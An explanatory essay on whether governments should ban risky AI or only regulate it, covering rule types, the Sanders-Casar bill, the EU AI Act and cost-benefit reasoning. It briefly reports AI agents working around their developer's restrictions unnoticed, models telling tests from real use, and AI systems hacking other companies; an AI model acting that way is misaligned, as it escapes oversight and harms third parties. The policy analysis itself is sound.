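# Prohibiting a Risky Technology or Only Setting Requirements for It

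## The question, the stages of a technology and the kinds of rule

A government that learns a technology could cause serious harm can forbid people to make it or let them make it under certain conditions. Governments now face this choice with artificial intelligence (AI). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, several AI developers could not rule out in 2025 that their new models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. They released the models anyway, with extra safeguards. The companies made that decision themselves. A government with the same evidence would have had to choose whether to forbid such models, hold each one back until its developer had proved that the safeguards worked, or require only tests and reports.

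Aircraft can crash and medicines can poison people, yet governments license both, while they forbid biological weapons outright. Since all three are dangerous, the question is what besides the existence of a risk determines whether governments prohibit a technology or only set requirements for it.

### Hazard and risk

A hazard is a way something can cause harm. Its risk combines how likely that harm is with how bad it would be. An AI model's ability to explain how to grow a dangerous virus is a hazard. The risk depends on how many people would try, how many of them would succeed only because of the model, and how many others would die. The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. By that measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths and a one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths both come to ten expected deaths. A government may still treat the two differently,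 because it can recover more easily from 100 deaths than from 10,000.

People who agree that a technology is hazardous can still disagree widely about the size of the risk. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, would lead to human extinction if people built it with anything like present techniques. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which describes how a treaty could postpone such systems, reports that many experts put the chance that future AI causes extinction at around 10%. There are no past cases from which to calculate either estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose useless or harmful rules, while one that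 waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed in the meantime.

Harm can also arise in different ways, and a rule that prevents one may miss another. In an accident, the technology fails although everyone involved wants it to work. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), recounts how an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018 after engineers had disabled an emergency brake that they feared would make the car look overcautious. In misuse, the technology works but its user intends harm. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyber operations.

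An AI system can also act against its makers' wishes. In July 2026, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the public learned that more than 1,000 AI agents at the developer OpenAI had found their own way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages as they worked around the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. This account comes from a politician who wants a ban, and the episode falls well short of what researchers call loss of control, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. But it illustrates why this kind of harm deserves separate treatment. A government can hope to prevent misuse by controlling who gets the technology, but a system that is running can act against its makers even if nobody misuses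 it.

### How developers make an AI model

A present-day AI model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the output is nonsense. In training, software gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the right one, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Nobody programs the model's abilities by hand, and some of them surprise the developer. This makes it hard to apply any rule that forbids a particular ability, because no one can be sure before training which abilities a model will have.

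Pre-training, the first and largest part of the work, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then refines the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding the outputs it wants and penalising others. Computing power, or "compute", means both the number of calculations this takes and the hardware that performs them. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

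Compute appeals to regulators because they can find and count it. Chips are physical, expensive and available from only a few suppliers, and a very large training run needs many of them. But compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, and it has been getting worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models calculate for longer when they answer. Developers can also train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. This gives the cheaper model much of the stronger one's ability without repeating the original expense.

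A finished model is, in effect, a large file of numbers called weights. Its developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, which lets it watch for misuse and cut off customers. Or it can publish the weights, so that anyone with suitable computers can download, run and alter the model, which is then called open-weight. This greatly benefits researchers and poorer organisations. But the developer cannot recall the file, see what people do with it or stop them from removing the safeguards. CFG puts the cost of removing safeguards by further training at as little as $200.

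### Where in a technology's life a rule can apply

A technology passes through research, building, release and use. A government can step in at any of these stages. In AI, building means training.

At the research stage, a rule restricts the search for knowledge or its publication. In 2014, for example, the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. For AI, PauseAI's *4 Levels of AI safety regulation* would let governments forbid the publication of new training architectures, the basic designs of models. PauseAI, an advocacy group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, cites the transformer, a published design that most leading models now use. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a legal analysis of AI licensing, also treats research as a danger separate from development, one that remains even where the state must approve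 each new model.

Nuclear power is the clearest precedent for control at the building stage. In the United States a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it, so the state can refuse before anything dangerous exists. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would control AI at the same stage. It would halt the construction of new data centres, the buildings that house the chips, until the United States has a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. PauseAI suggests a more direct rule, a cap on the compute used in any one training run.

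Medicines are the familiar case of control at release. A company may discover a drug and test it in the laboratory and then in patients, but it may not market the drug until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the results. The AI equivalent is a mandatory test before a developer offers a model to the public, or a ban on publishing the weights of a model that fails. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an unapproved drug does little harm in locked storage, whereas thieves can copy a trained model and a developer can lose control of one by mistake. CFG points out that Meta's LLaMA model got out in a release the company had not intended. Developers also use new models internally, sometimes before any customer sees them, and a rule that begins at public release does not cover that use. Tests also do not always reveal what a model will do later. According to the *International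 AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use.

Rules at the stage of use apply to whoever uses the technology, as speed limits apply to drivers. For AI, PauseAI gives the example of a ban on giving a model dangerous instructions.

PauseAI ranks its proposals in four levels, from use at the bottom through release and training runs to hardware and algorithms at the top, and holds that each level protects more than the one below it. Rules on use depend on the good behaviour of possibly millions of people, rules on release depend on a few developers, and rules on training prevent the dangerous model from coming into existence. This argument about protection is persuasive, especially for systems that might act against their makers. But PauseAI wants a halt, and its ranking leaves out the benefits lost through early rules. A limit on training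 also stops models that would have turned out harmless and useful, because nobody can yet tell them apart from the dangerous ones.

A single law can cover several stages. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, governs the development, deployment, distribution and use of AI systems (Chee, Koh and Lee, 2026, *Global tug of war over AI rules*).

### Kinds of rule, from the strictest to the loosest

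The choice of which stage to regulate is separate from the choice of how strict the rule should be. The table lists the rules from the one that leaves a maker the least freedom to the one that leaves the most.

| Kind of rule | What it does |
|---|---|
| Prohibition | Forbids making the technology, whatever precautions the maker takes |
| Moratorium, or pause | Forbids making it until a set date, or until a stated condition holds |
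| Conditional prohibition | Forbids making it until the maker has shown that it meets a stated standard |
| Requirement | Lets people make it but says how, for example with tests, safeguards or reports |
| Use rule | Leaves the making free and limits what people do with the technology |
| Liability | Leaves making and use free, and obliges those responsible to pay for harm afterwards |

A moratorium ends for everyone at once, while a conditional prohibition is lifted separately for each maker that proves its case. The wording of actual proposals often obscures this difference. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a statement calling for a "prohibition" on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it. The statement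 describes a moratorium, because no single company could meet those conditions by its own efforts. Aircraft certification is a conditional prohibition. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves a design, and separately approves the manufacture of copies, for each maker that can show its aircraft meets the standard. PauseAI's suggestion that developers should have to prove a model safe before they may train it would apply the same principle to AI.

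In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, published five principles for AI law, most of which set requirements. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that companies would have to assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), disclose serious incidents, and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Amodei's list also includes a stricter measure, which would let the government block a release, or even a training run, that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

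The word "prohibition" in a statute can mean several things. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of AI laws, separates prohibitions on a capability, on a use and on an outcome. A law against AI systems that can design pathogens concerns a capability, and can stop a developer from building such systems. A law against using AI to design pathogens is a use rule, whatever its title, and leaves the developer free to build them.

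Liability is harder to assign to one stage. It takes effect only after harm, which suggests that it belongs with use, but a developer that expects to pay damages may decide not to release a model, or not to train it, as PauseAI acknowledges. This incentive weakens when the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay.

The list excludes companies' voluntary commitments. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that describe what they will do as their models grow more capable. Only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into legal requirements.

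### The debate in late 2026

For years, the people calling for limits on AI development were mostly outside the companies. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The rest of the industry did not join them. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that other technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Earlier in September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

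On 30 November, the day Amodei's principles appeared, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called it imperative to keep building smarter AI and also proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Laboratories would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This is the outline of a conditional prohibition, but it has few details so far. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that the company did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

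AI legislation has largely stalled in Washington, so it is unclear whether any of this will become law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Stanton quotes one public affairs scholar who expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass, and another who thinks some Republicans may now cooperate. Amodei supports legislation on the grounds that voluntary restraint fails if a single company defects.

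The same worry about defection, raised to the level of countries, lies behind much of the opposition to a ban. Most criticism of a moratorium on superintelligence concerns whether it is feasible, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a study of the incentives that states face. Three arguments against prohibition matter most here:

- Refusing to build is a dominated strategy, a choice that does worse than some other available choice whatever the other players do, as *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* contends about a global pause in AI development.
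- Requirements are the better policy whatever the facts turn out to be, because they reduce the danger and keep the benefits that a prohibition would give up.
- Prohibition fails once a capability is widely available, because it then restrains only the people who obey it.

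## When a requirement amounts to a prohibition

Suppose a law let companies train an AI model only after proving that no user could ever get it to help build a weapon. Nobody knows how to produce such a proof, so the law would stop training just as a prohibition would. Medicines law also forbids the sale of every new drug until a regulator approves it, but few people call it a ban, because the US regulator approves dozens of new drugs in a typical year. How strict a rule is in practice depends on how hard its standard is to meet, which can change while the wording stays the same. If someone discovered how to produce the proof about weapons, the imagined law would become an ordinary licensing requirement.

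A rule's title is therefore a poor guide to its effect. It is better to check who must prove what to whom, and whether the rule can be lifted without new legislation.

In 1976, for example, California barred new nuclear power plants until the federal government approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste. Decades later, the government still had not approved one. The rule could end without a new law, but it was a moratorium because utilities could do nothing to meet its condition themselves. If California had instead required each utility to show that it could store its own waste safely, the rule would have been a conditional prohibition, and utilities would have had a reason to work on the problem.

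The test can also show that a rule is milder than it sounds. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from 2025, nobody may deploy an advanced AI system without complying with a federal testing programme. The fine is at least $1 million for each day of violation, according to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*. But the rule is a requirement, despite being worded as a prohibition, because the developer only has to take part in the tests, which any company willing to cooperate can do.

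### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026, and whose text they released on 23 September, contains three kinds of rules. One is a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. It is a prohibition in the strict sense because nothing a developer proves can earn an exception, and only Congress could lift the ban, by passing another law.

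The bill would also pause work on "advanced AI", meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. This moratorium could end without further legislation, unlike the halt to data-centre construction that Sanders proposed in the U.S. Senate in March, which would last until Congress passed a law on AI's dangers. But companies could not shorten the moratorium by making their models safer. Its length would depend on politicians, since Congress would have to fund the department and the Senate would have to confirm its head. An administration slow to hire staff would prolong it, whether or not it meant to.

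Once the pause ended, developers and sellers of advanced AI would each need a charter from the new department. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The charter requirement is a conditional prohibition, because each company would have to prove its own case to a named authority. Nobody can yet tell how strict it would be, since the department would write the standard. Most developers could carry on if the department required a competent risk assessment, but the pause would in effect continue if it required proof that a system could never escape its maker's control.

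A person who breaks the ban or the pause, or tries to get around them, could spend up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what they call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so a developer whose existing model met the definition could lose it.

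The bill had no number when Roll Call reported on it on 23 September, and Congress has not passed it. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), it is unlikely to pass in the present Republican-controlled Congress. If the bill has not passed when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Several employees of AI companies have endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Campaigners for AI safety do not all fully support it. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

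### Which systems the ban would cover

The sponsors have described superintelligence in at least three ways. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders published a news release and a separate summary on 3 September that differ from each other, and the text that followed differs from both.

| Version | Comparison with people | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| News release, 3 September | Surpasses human intelligence | Could overthrow governments, or has dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands |
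| Summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so | Could disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government |
| Bill text, as Stan reports it | Beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks | Could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |

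The difference between the summary and the text matters for existing systems, because matching people is easier than beating them and a "broad range" of tasks may be far fewer than "most". The leading general-purpose models already write software, translate, summarise documents and answer examination questions at least as well as most people. A prosecutor could reasonably call that a broad range, so the summary's wording may well cover the best models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now sell. It could also cover some weaker open-weight models, if cheap further training would bring them to the human level.

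Under the text, those companies would have a better defence. A court would need a list of cognitive domains to decide whether a model beats people in most of them, and no agreed list exists. It would also have to decide which people to compare the model with. A model might outperform the average adult in 60 domains out of 100 but the best specialists in only ten. It would be superintelligent if compared with the average adult, and its makers may go to prison, but it would be legal if compared with the specialists. Neither wording covers a chess program, which beats every human player but has only one skill.

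Another clause may affect existing systems more than the main definition does. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes the capacity for self-modification as a warning sign, which would be much milder than a ban. If Roll Call's account is right, the clause might cover some of the models that developers released in 2025 without being able to rule out that the models could help with weapons. The word "deceive" is broader still, since even a poker program deceives its opponents when it bluffs.

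The pause has a clearer boundary, and it would affect far more systems. A developer using 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days. The leading developers have many times that number of chips. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 had already passed the threshold in 2023. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of the medical breakthroughs that AI might bring, but the pause would also apply to medical models above the threshold.

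### Marcus's objections and Aguirre's alternative

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, opposes the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), although he told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency and thinks a pause of several years may be necessary. He wrote on the day of the announcement, so his objections concern the summary and not the later text.

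He mainly objects that a permanent and unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI is too broad and would leave the United States behind. The summary describes a ban on development and deployment and does not mention research. But researchers can't study a superhuman system directly unless someone builds one, so the ban would still prevent some research. The ban would be unilateral in that it would not wait for international agreements, though the bill would commit the United States to seeking agreements against superintelligence everywhere. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, resist a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

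Marcus also calls the proposal naive about benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do, and fears that it would let authoritarians "play games with the rules". The problem of the 100 domains supports his view, because officials who choose the domains and the people for comparison could rule against one company's model and allow an equally capable one from a rival. The later text raises the threshold but still leaves these choices to officials.

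His remaining objection, that the bill focuses on hypothetical dangers and ignores present ones, is weaker, because the new agency would also oversee the removal of abilities such as conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. According to the senator's office, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged in the preceding weeks that their AI systems had hacked into other companies.

In place of the permanent ban, Marcus recommends wording by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre would let developers continue with narrow tools, and with systems that they can reasonably expect to stay well below the current frontier in software development, cyber operations and autonomy. They could build systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy "only if and when" they showed "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that alignment,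 control and oversight were sufficient. (Alignment means that a system pursues the aims its makers intend.)

This is a conditional prohibition. The developer must prove to an independent authority that its safeguards suffice, and if it does, the rule lifts for that developer without a vote in Congress. At first, it might stop exactly the same projects as the Sanders-Casar ban, because perhaps no developer could give high assurance about a system more capable than people. The effects of the two would differ later. Marcus argues that a high bar gives companies an incentive to meet it, whereas only an act of Congress could undo a permanent ban. A company that knows what would satisfy the authority can fund research to achieve it. Under the permanent ban, the same research would help the company only if it also persuaded a majority of legislators.

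The permanent ban has an advantage that Marcus does not discuss. Companies can lobby an authority, a president can replace its leaders, and its staff may come to depend on the industry for information and future jobs. If the authority wrongly accepts a proof, the dangerous system gets built. Requiring an act of Congress to lift the ban makes that mistake less likely, but it also makes the opposite mistake, blocking a system that has become safe, harder to correct. The choice depends on how harmful each mistake would be and how far one trusts the authority. Aguirre's wording requires a great deal of that trust, since somebody would have to decide what counts as "sufficient" and "high assurance".

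### OpenAI's proposed limits and Kaplan's reply

The capability limits that OpenAI outlined in *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026 similarly make permission depend on proof. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, want laboratories to agree on the limits and revise them over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

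The proposal doesn't name anyone to judge the proof. This matters because companies have made conditional promises before, and in each case the company itself decides whether the condition holds. The senator's office quotes Meta and OpenAI as saying in 2025 that they would stop development if their systems outgrew their ability to operate them safely, and Anthropic as making a similar commitment in 2023. Casar objects that firms in no other industry set the rules by their own tolerance for risk. An agreement among laboratories would be better than separate promises if the laboratories could check one another, but they would still have a common interest in a lenient standard.

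A limit also needs a measure of ability. The one that Altman and Brockman suggest comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and is called perplexity. It shows how well a model predicts text. The tester feeds the model a passage word by word (strictly, in units called tokens, which are often parts of words) and notes the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

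perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the limit would be a minimum. Laboratories might agree that nobody may go below 5 on a chosen body of text without first showing adequate safeguards. Perplexity is appealing partly because it is a single number, which avoids any argument about how many human domains a model has mastered.

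Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This training can teach a model to use tools, find errors in its own work and persist with a long project, without necessarily improving its prediction of ordinary text. Two models with the same perplexity can therefore differ greatly in what they can do. A laboratory near the limit could keep adding such abilities, or train its model to predict the test passages badly without losing its other skills.

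Kaplan's objections are to the measure used, and they don't refute the principle of conditional limits. But a conditional rule needs some measure to determine when its condition applies, and developers who want to continue will look for whatever the measure leaves out.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The European Union already has a law with a list of prohibited AI practices, and it shows how much depends on the verb. Article 5 of the AI Act covers, among other things:

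- systems that manipulate people, or exploit their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm
- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment
- predictions that someone will commit a crime, if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits
- databases for face recognition built by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons

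The Act forbids placing a system for these practices on the market, putting it into service or using it. It also forbids police, with exceptions, from identifying people in public spaces in real time by their faces or other biometric data, but this ban covers only use, so companies may still make and sell the equipment.

The prohibitions in Article 5 of the Act apply to releasing and using a system, not to building one. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, except for tests in real-world conditions. It separately exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A company may therefore build a social-scoring system in its laboratory, provided it obeys other European law. The Act does influence development indirectly, because makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, must meet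 standards on data, documentation and human oversight before selling them.

That is adequate for social scoring, which harms people only when someone applies it to them, but not for a system that might act against its makers while they are still testing it. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* warns that legislators may nonetheless copy this model for a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as able as people at most tasks. Companies could then build such systems internally and treat fines as a cost of doing business. The fines are large, however, at up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The essay also goes too far in saying the Act takes effect only once harm is measurable. Regulators can act as soon as a forbidden system is on the market, although even that is too late for a danger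 that arises during training or internal use.

### Defining a ban by outcome or by proxy

A ban on building has to specify in advance what developers may not build. Some proposals define the forbidden system by its outcome, as any AI that could lead to human extinction. Supporters of a ban want to prevent that outcome, but nobody can observe it in time to enforce the law. The second half of the Sanders-Casar definition, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, has much the same problem, because only the event itself would conclusively demonstrate that ability. Before then, a prosecutor would have to rely on predictions from tests, and some models can distinguish tests from real use.

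*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* recommends precise thresholds for the abilities that would make a catastrophe possible, such as autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception. It models these on nuclear arms control, citing limits of 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg over 300 km. The comparison is looser than the essay suggests. International inspectors use the two weights to judge how much material could make a bomb, and the missile figures come from an informal arrangement on exports, so none of them is a treaty ban. A bomb also needs a certain amount of plutonium for physical reasons, but nobody has found a comparable quantity for deception.

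A threshold based on abilities may also leave a developer unsure whether a planned training run is a crime, because a model's abilities become clear only after training. This is unfair to a developer who could face 20 years in prison. American courts might also strike down the law, since they can invalidate a criminal statute that is too vague to give people fair notice of what it forbids.

This is why legislators turn to proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the danger. Computing power is the most common, because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But a very large model that only forecast the weather would exceed a computing threshold, while a smaller model that copied the abilities of a dangerous one might not. A given ability also takes less computation as methods improve. Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with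 fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act sets its threshold at 10^26, so it would not have covered them. Lowering the threshold to 10^25, as Sanders and Casar do, covers more dangerous models but also more harmless ones.

Companies will adapt to any fixed number. The essay compares this to tax avoidance, in which a multinational obeys the letter of the law but escapes most of the tax that legislators meant it to pay. A government can tolerate that loss of revenue, but a ban on AGI would fail if developers avoided 80% of it.

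How much a crude proxy matters depends on what happens to a developer who crosses the threshold. The EU AI Act also uses 10^25 operations, and presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer then has extra duties to test the model and report serious incidents, but may present evidence that the presumption is wrong. If the model is harmless, the developer has to do some unnecessary paperwork. The Sanders-Casar bill uses the same number to decide which projects must stop, so the developer of a harmless model would have to halt the project for as long as the pause lasted.

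## What must be added to a risk before it supports a prohibition

Many chemotherapy drugs are poisonous enough to kill a patient. Companies still make them legally, because untreated cancer kills far more people than the drugs do and hospitals can control the dose. Everyone agrees about the risk, but it doesn't settle whether the drugs should exist. To get from a grave risk to a prohibition, an argument needs three further premises. In full, it runs:

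1. The technology carries a grave risk.
2. No available requirement would bring that risk low enough.
3. A prohibition would bring it lower.
4. The benefits that people would give up do not outweigh the difference.

For chemotherapy the argument breaks down, because dosing rules reduce the danger enough and a ban would cost patients years of life.

A grave risk doesn't by itself support a requirement either. A compulsory test that every dangerous model passes costs money and protects nobody, so anyone who proposes a test has to show that it would identify at least some dangerous models.

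How low a technology's risk must be for it to be allowed depends on the benefits and drawbacks of prohibiting it. The required level can't be zero, since governments license aircraft that occasionally crash.

### Comparing the two rules

If a government can put numbers on the harm and the benefits, a prohibition is the better rule when

(probability of harm under requirements − probability of harm under prohibition) × loss > benefit forgone.

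The loss is how bad the harm would be if it happened. The benefit forgone is what people would gain under the requirements but not under the prohibition. The probability of harm under a prohibition is rarely zero, because some people may evade it.

If a hypothetical technology has a benefit of 10 and a possible loss of 100, in the same unit, the gap between the two probabilities must exceed 10 ÷ 100, or 10 percentage points, to support a prohibition.

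| Probability under requirements | Probability under prohibition | Expected loss avoided by prohibiting | Benefit forgone | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3% | 12 | 10 | Prohibition |
| 9% | 3% | 6 | 10 | Requirements |
| 15% | 8% | 7 | 10 | Requirements |
| 40% | 35% | 5 | 10 | Requirements |

A prohibition does the least good against the most dangerous technology here, the one with a 40% chance of disaster, because most of the danger would remain even under a ban. Someone can therefore accept a campaigner's estimate of the danger and still reasonably oppose the ban.

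There are hardly any real estimates of these quantities. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates some for an imaginary AI laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. Gan takes the starting estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the laboratory goes at full speed from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates the best experts at virtually every mental task, there is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. If the laboratory spent a period only on safety research before developing its models, the chance would fall to 8%, but customers would lose 13% of the value of five years' service.

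Gan does not convert the catastrophe and the lost services into one unit, but we can use the formula to compare them. The delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by 67 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the catastrophe would be worse than losing about a fifth of five years' services (0.13 ÷ 0.67). Permanent loss of control would surely be worse than that. But this compares a halt with no rule at all. Suppose that tests and safeguards alone could cut the probability from 75% to 12%, without any loss to customers. The halt would then lower it by only 4 more points, and would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe were more than three times as bad as losing all five years' services.

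Whether requirements could achieve anything like that depends on how much a month of safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet a monthly risk cap of roughly 1%. Even with all its computing power devoted to safety, the laboratory would need about 17 months to meet the cap. It has 30 months in total, because Gan assumes that a longer delay would let a rival overtake it. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the laboratory could not meet both the cap and the deadline under any rule.

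### Where else someone could stop the harm

A government worried about how people will use a technology has alternatives to prohibiting it. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) divides deliberate misuse into steps. Someone acquires the AI and whatever else the plan needs, they carry out the misuse, it harms people, and society responds.

The first place to intervene is the capability. Developers can remove sexual images from an image model's training data, refuse certain requests or turn away certain customers. Governments can restrict AI chips, or the things other than AI that a criminal needs, since nobody can make a poison from a recipe without the ingredients. Later, email providers can filter out fraud and social media platforms can label fake images. After the harm, courts can punish the culprit. The law can also give companies between the culprit and the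 victim a reason to take care. For example, American cardholders can challenge fraudulent charges above $50, which gives card companies a reason to invest in security.

Later interventions are usually more precise, because people know more by then about what happened. When someone asks a model how to break into a network, its developer often can't tell whether the question comes from a thief or from a security consultant whom the owner has hired. Police investigating a break-in usually can. Restrictions on capabilities therefore tend to hurt legitimate users as well, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They measure it with two ratios:

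value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses)

A restriction prevents more harm than it costs when the product of the two exceeds 1.

Suppose a model has 1,000 legitimate uses that each produce 1 unit of benefit and 10 misuses that each do 50 units of harm. The value ratio is 500 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5. A filter that blocks 80% of misuses and 5% of legitimate uses has a targetedness ratio of 16. The product of the two ratios is 8, which equals the 400 units of harm the filter prevents divided by the 50 units of benefit it blocks. A perfectly effective prohibition blocks every use, so its targetedness ratio is 1 and the product is 0.5. It prevents 500 units of harm but loses 1,000 units of benefit.

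If each misuse does 500 of harm instead, the prohibition narrowly becomes the better choice. The filter prevents 4,000 of harm and destroys use worth 50, for a net gain of 3,950. The prohibition prevents 5,000 of harm and destroys use worth 1,000, for a net gain of 4,000. The filter still has the better product, at 80 against 5. Anderljung and Hazell's measure is good for deciding whether a restriction is better than nothing, but it can mislead a government choosing between two restrictions. That government has to compare the harm that the filter misses (1,000) with the extra use that the prohibition destroys (950), as the earlier formula does.

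They give three conditions that favour restricting a capability itself:

- Interventions elsewhere are too weak. There is no good defence against nuclear weapons, and the threat of retaliation could lead to a wider war, so governments try to limit who gets them.
- The harm is large. It may outweigh the benefits, as with an app designed to undress people in photographs. Or it may be so severe in absolute terms that it justifies the expense of a carefully designed restriction, even on a technology that does more good than harm.
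- The restriction can be targeted, so that it affects legitimate users little.

Anderljung and Hazell take their example of a severe harm from drug discovery. In 2021, two researchers took a program that designs medicines and reversed the setting that penalised toxic molecules. Within hours, the program, running on a 2015 laptop, had listed more than 40,000 toxins and predicted that some would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell do not recommend banning such programs, but they would keep them on their owners' servers, block the most toxic results and let approved researchers apply for access. They think controls on chemical suppliers probably matter even more. Because fraudulent emails often look just like marketing, Anderljung and Hazell doubt that a model could refuse to write them without frustrating honest customers.

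So even a capability that meets all three conditions may need only a requirement. But Anderljung and Hazell write about deliberate misuse, and intervening at the later steps of their chain helps much less against an AI system that acts against its makers. Courts can't deter a system by threatening it with prison, and if people have lost control of it, they may be unable to limit the damage. That makes it more plausible that only a restriction on the capability would work. Such a restriction would still be hard to target, since developers can't yet tell before training which systems will be dangerous.

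### The advocates' case

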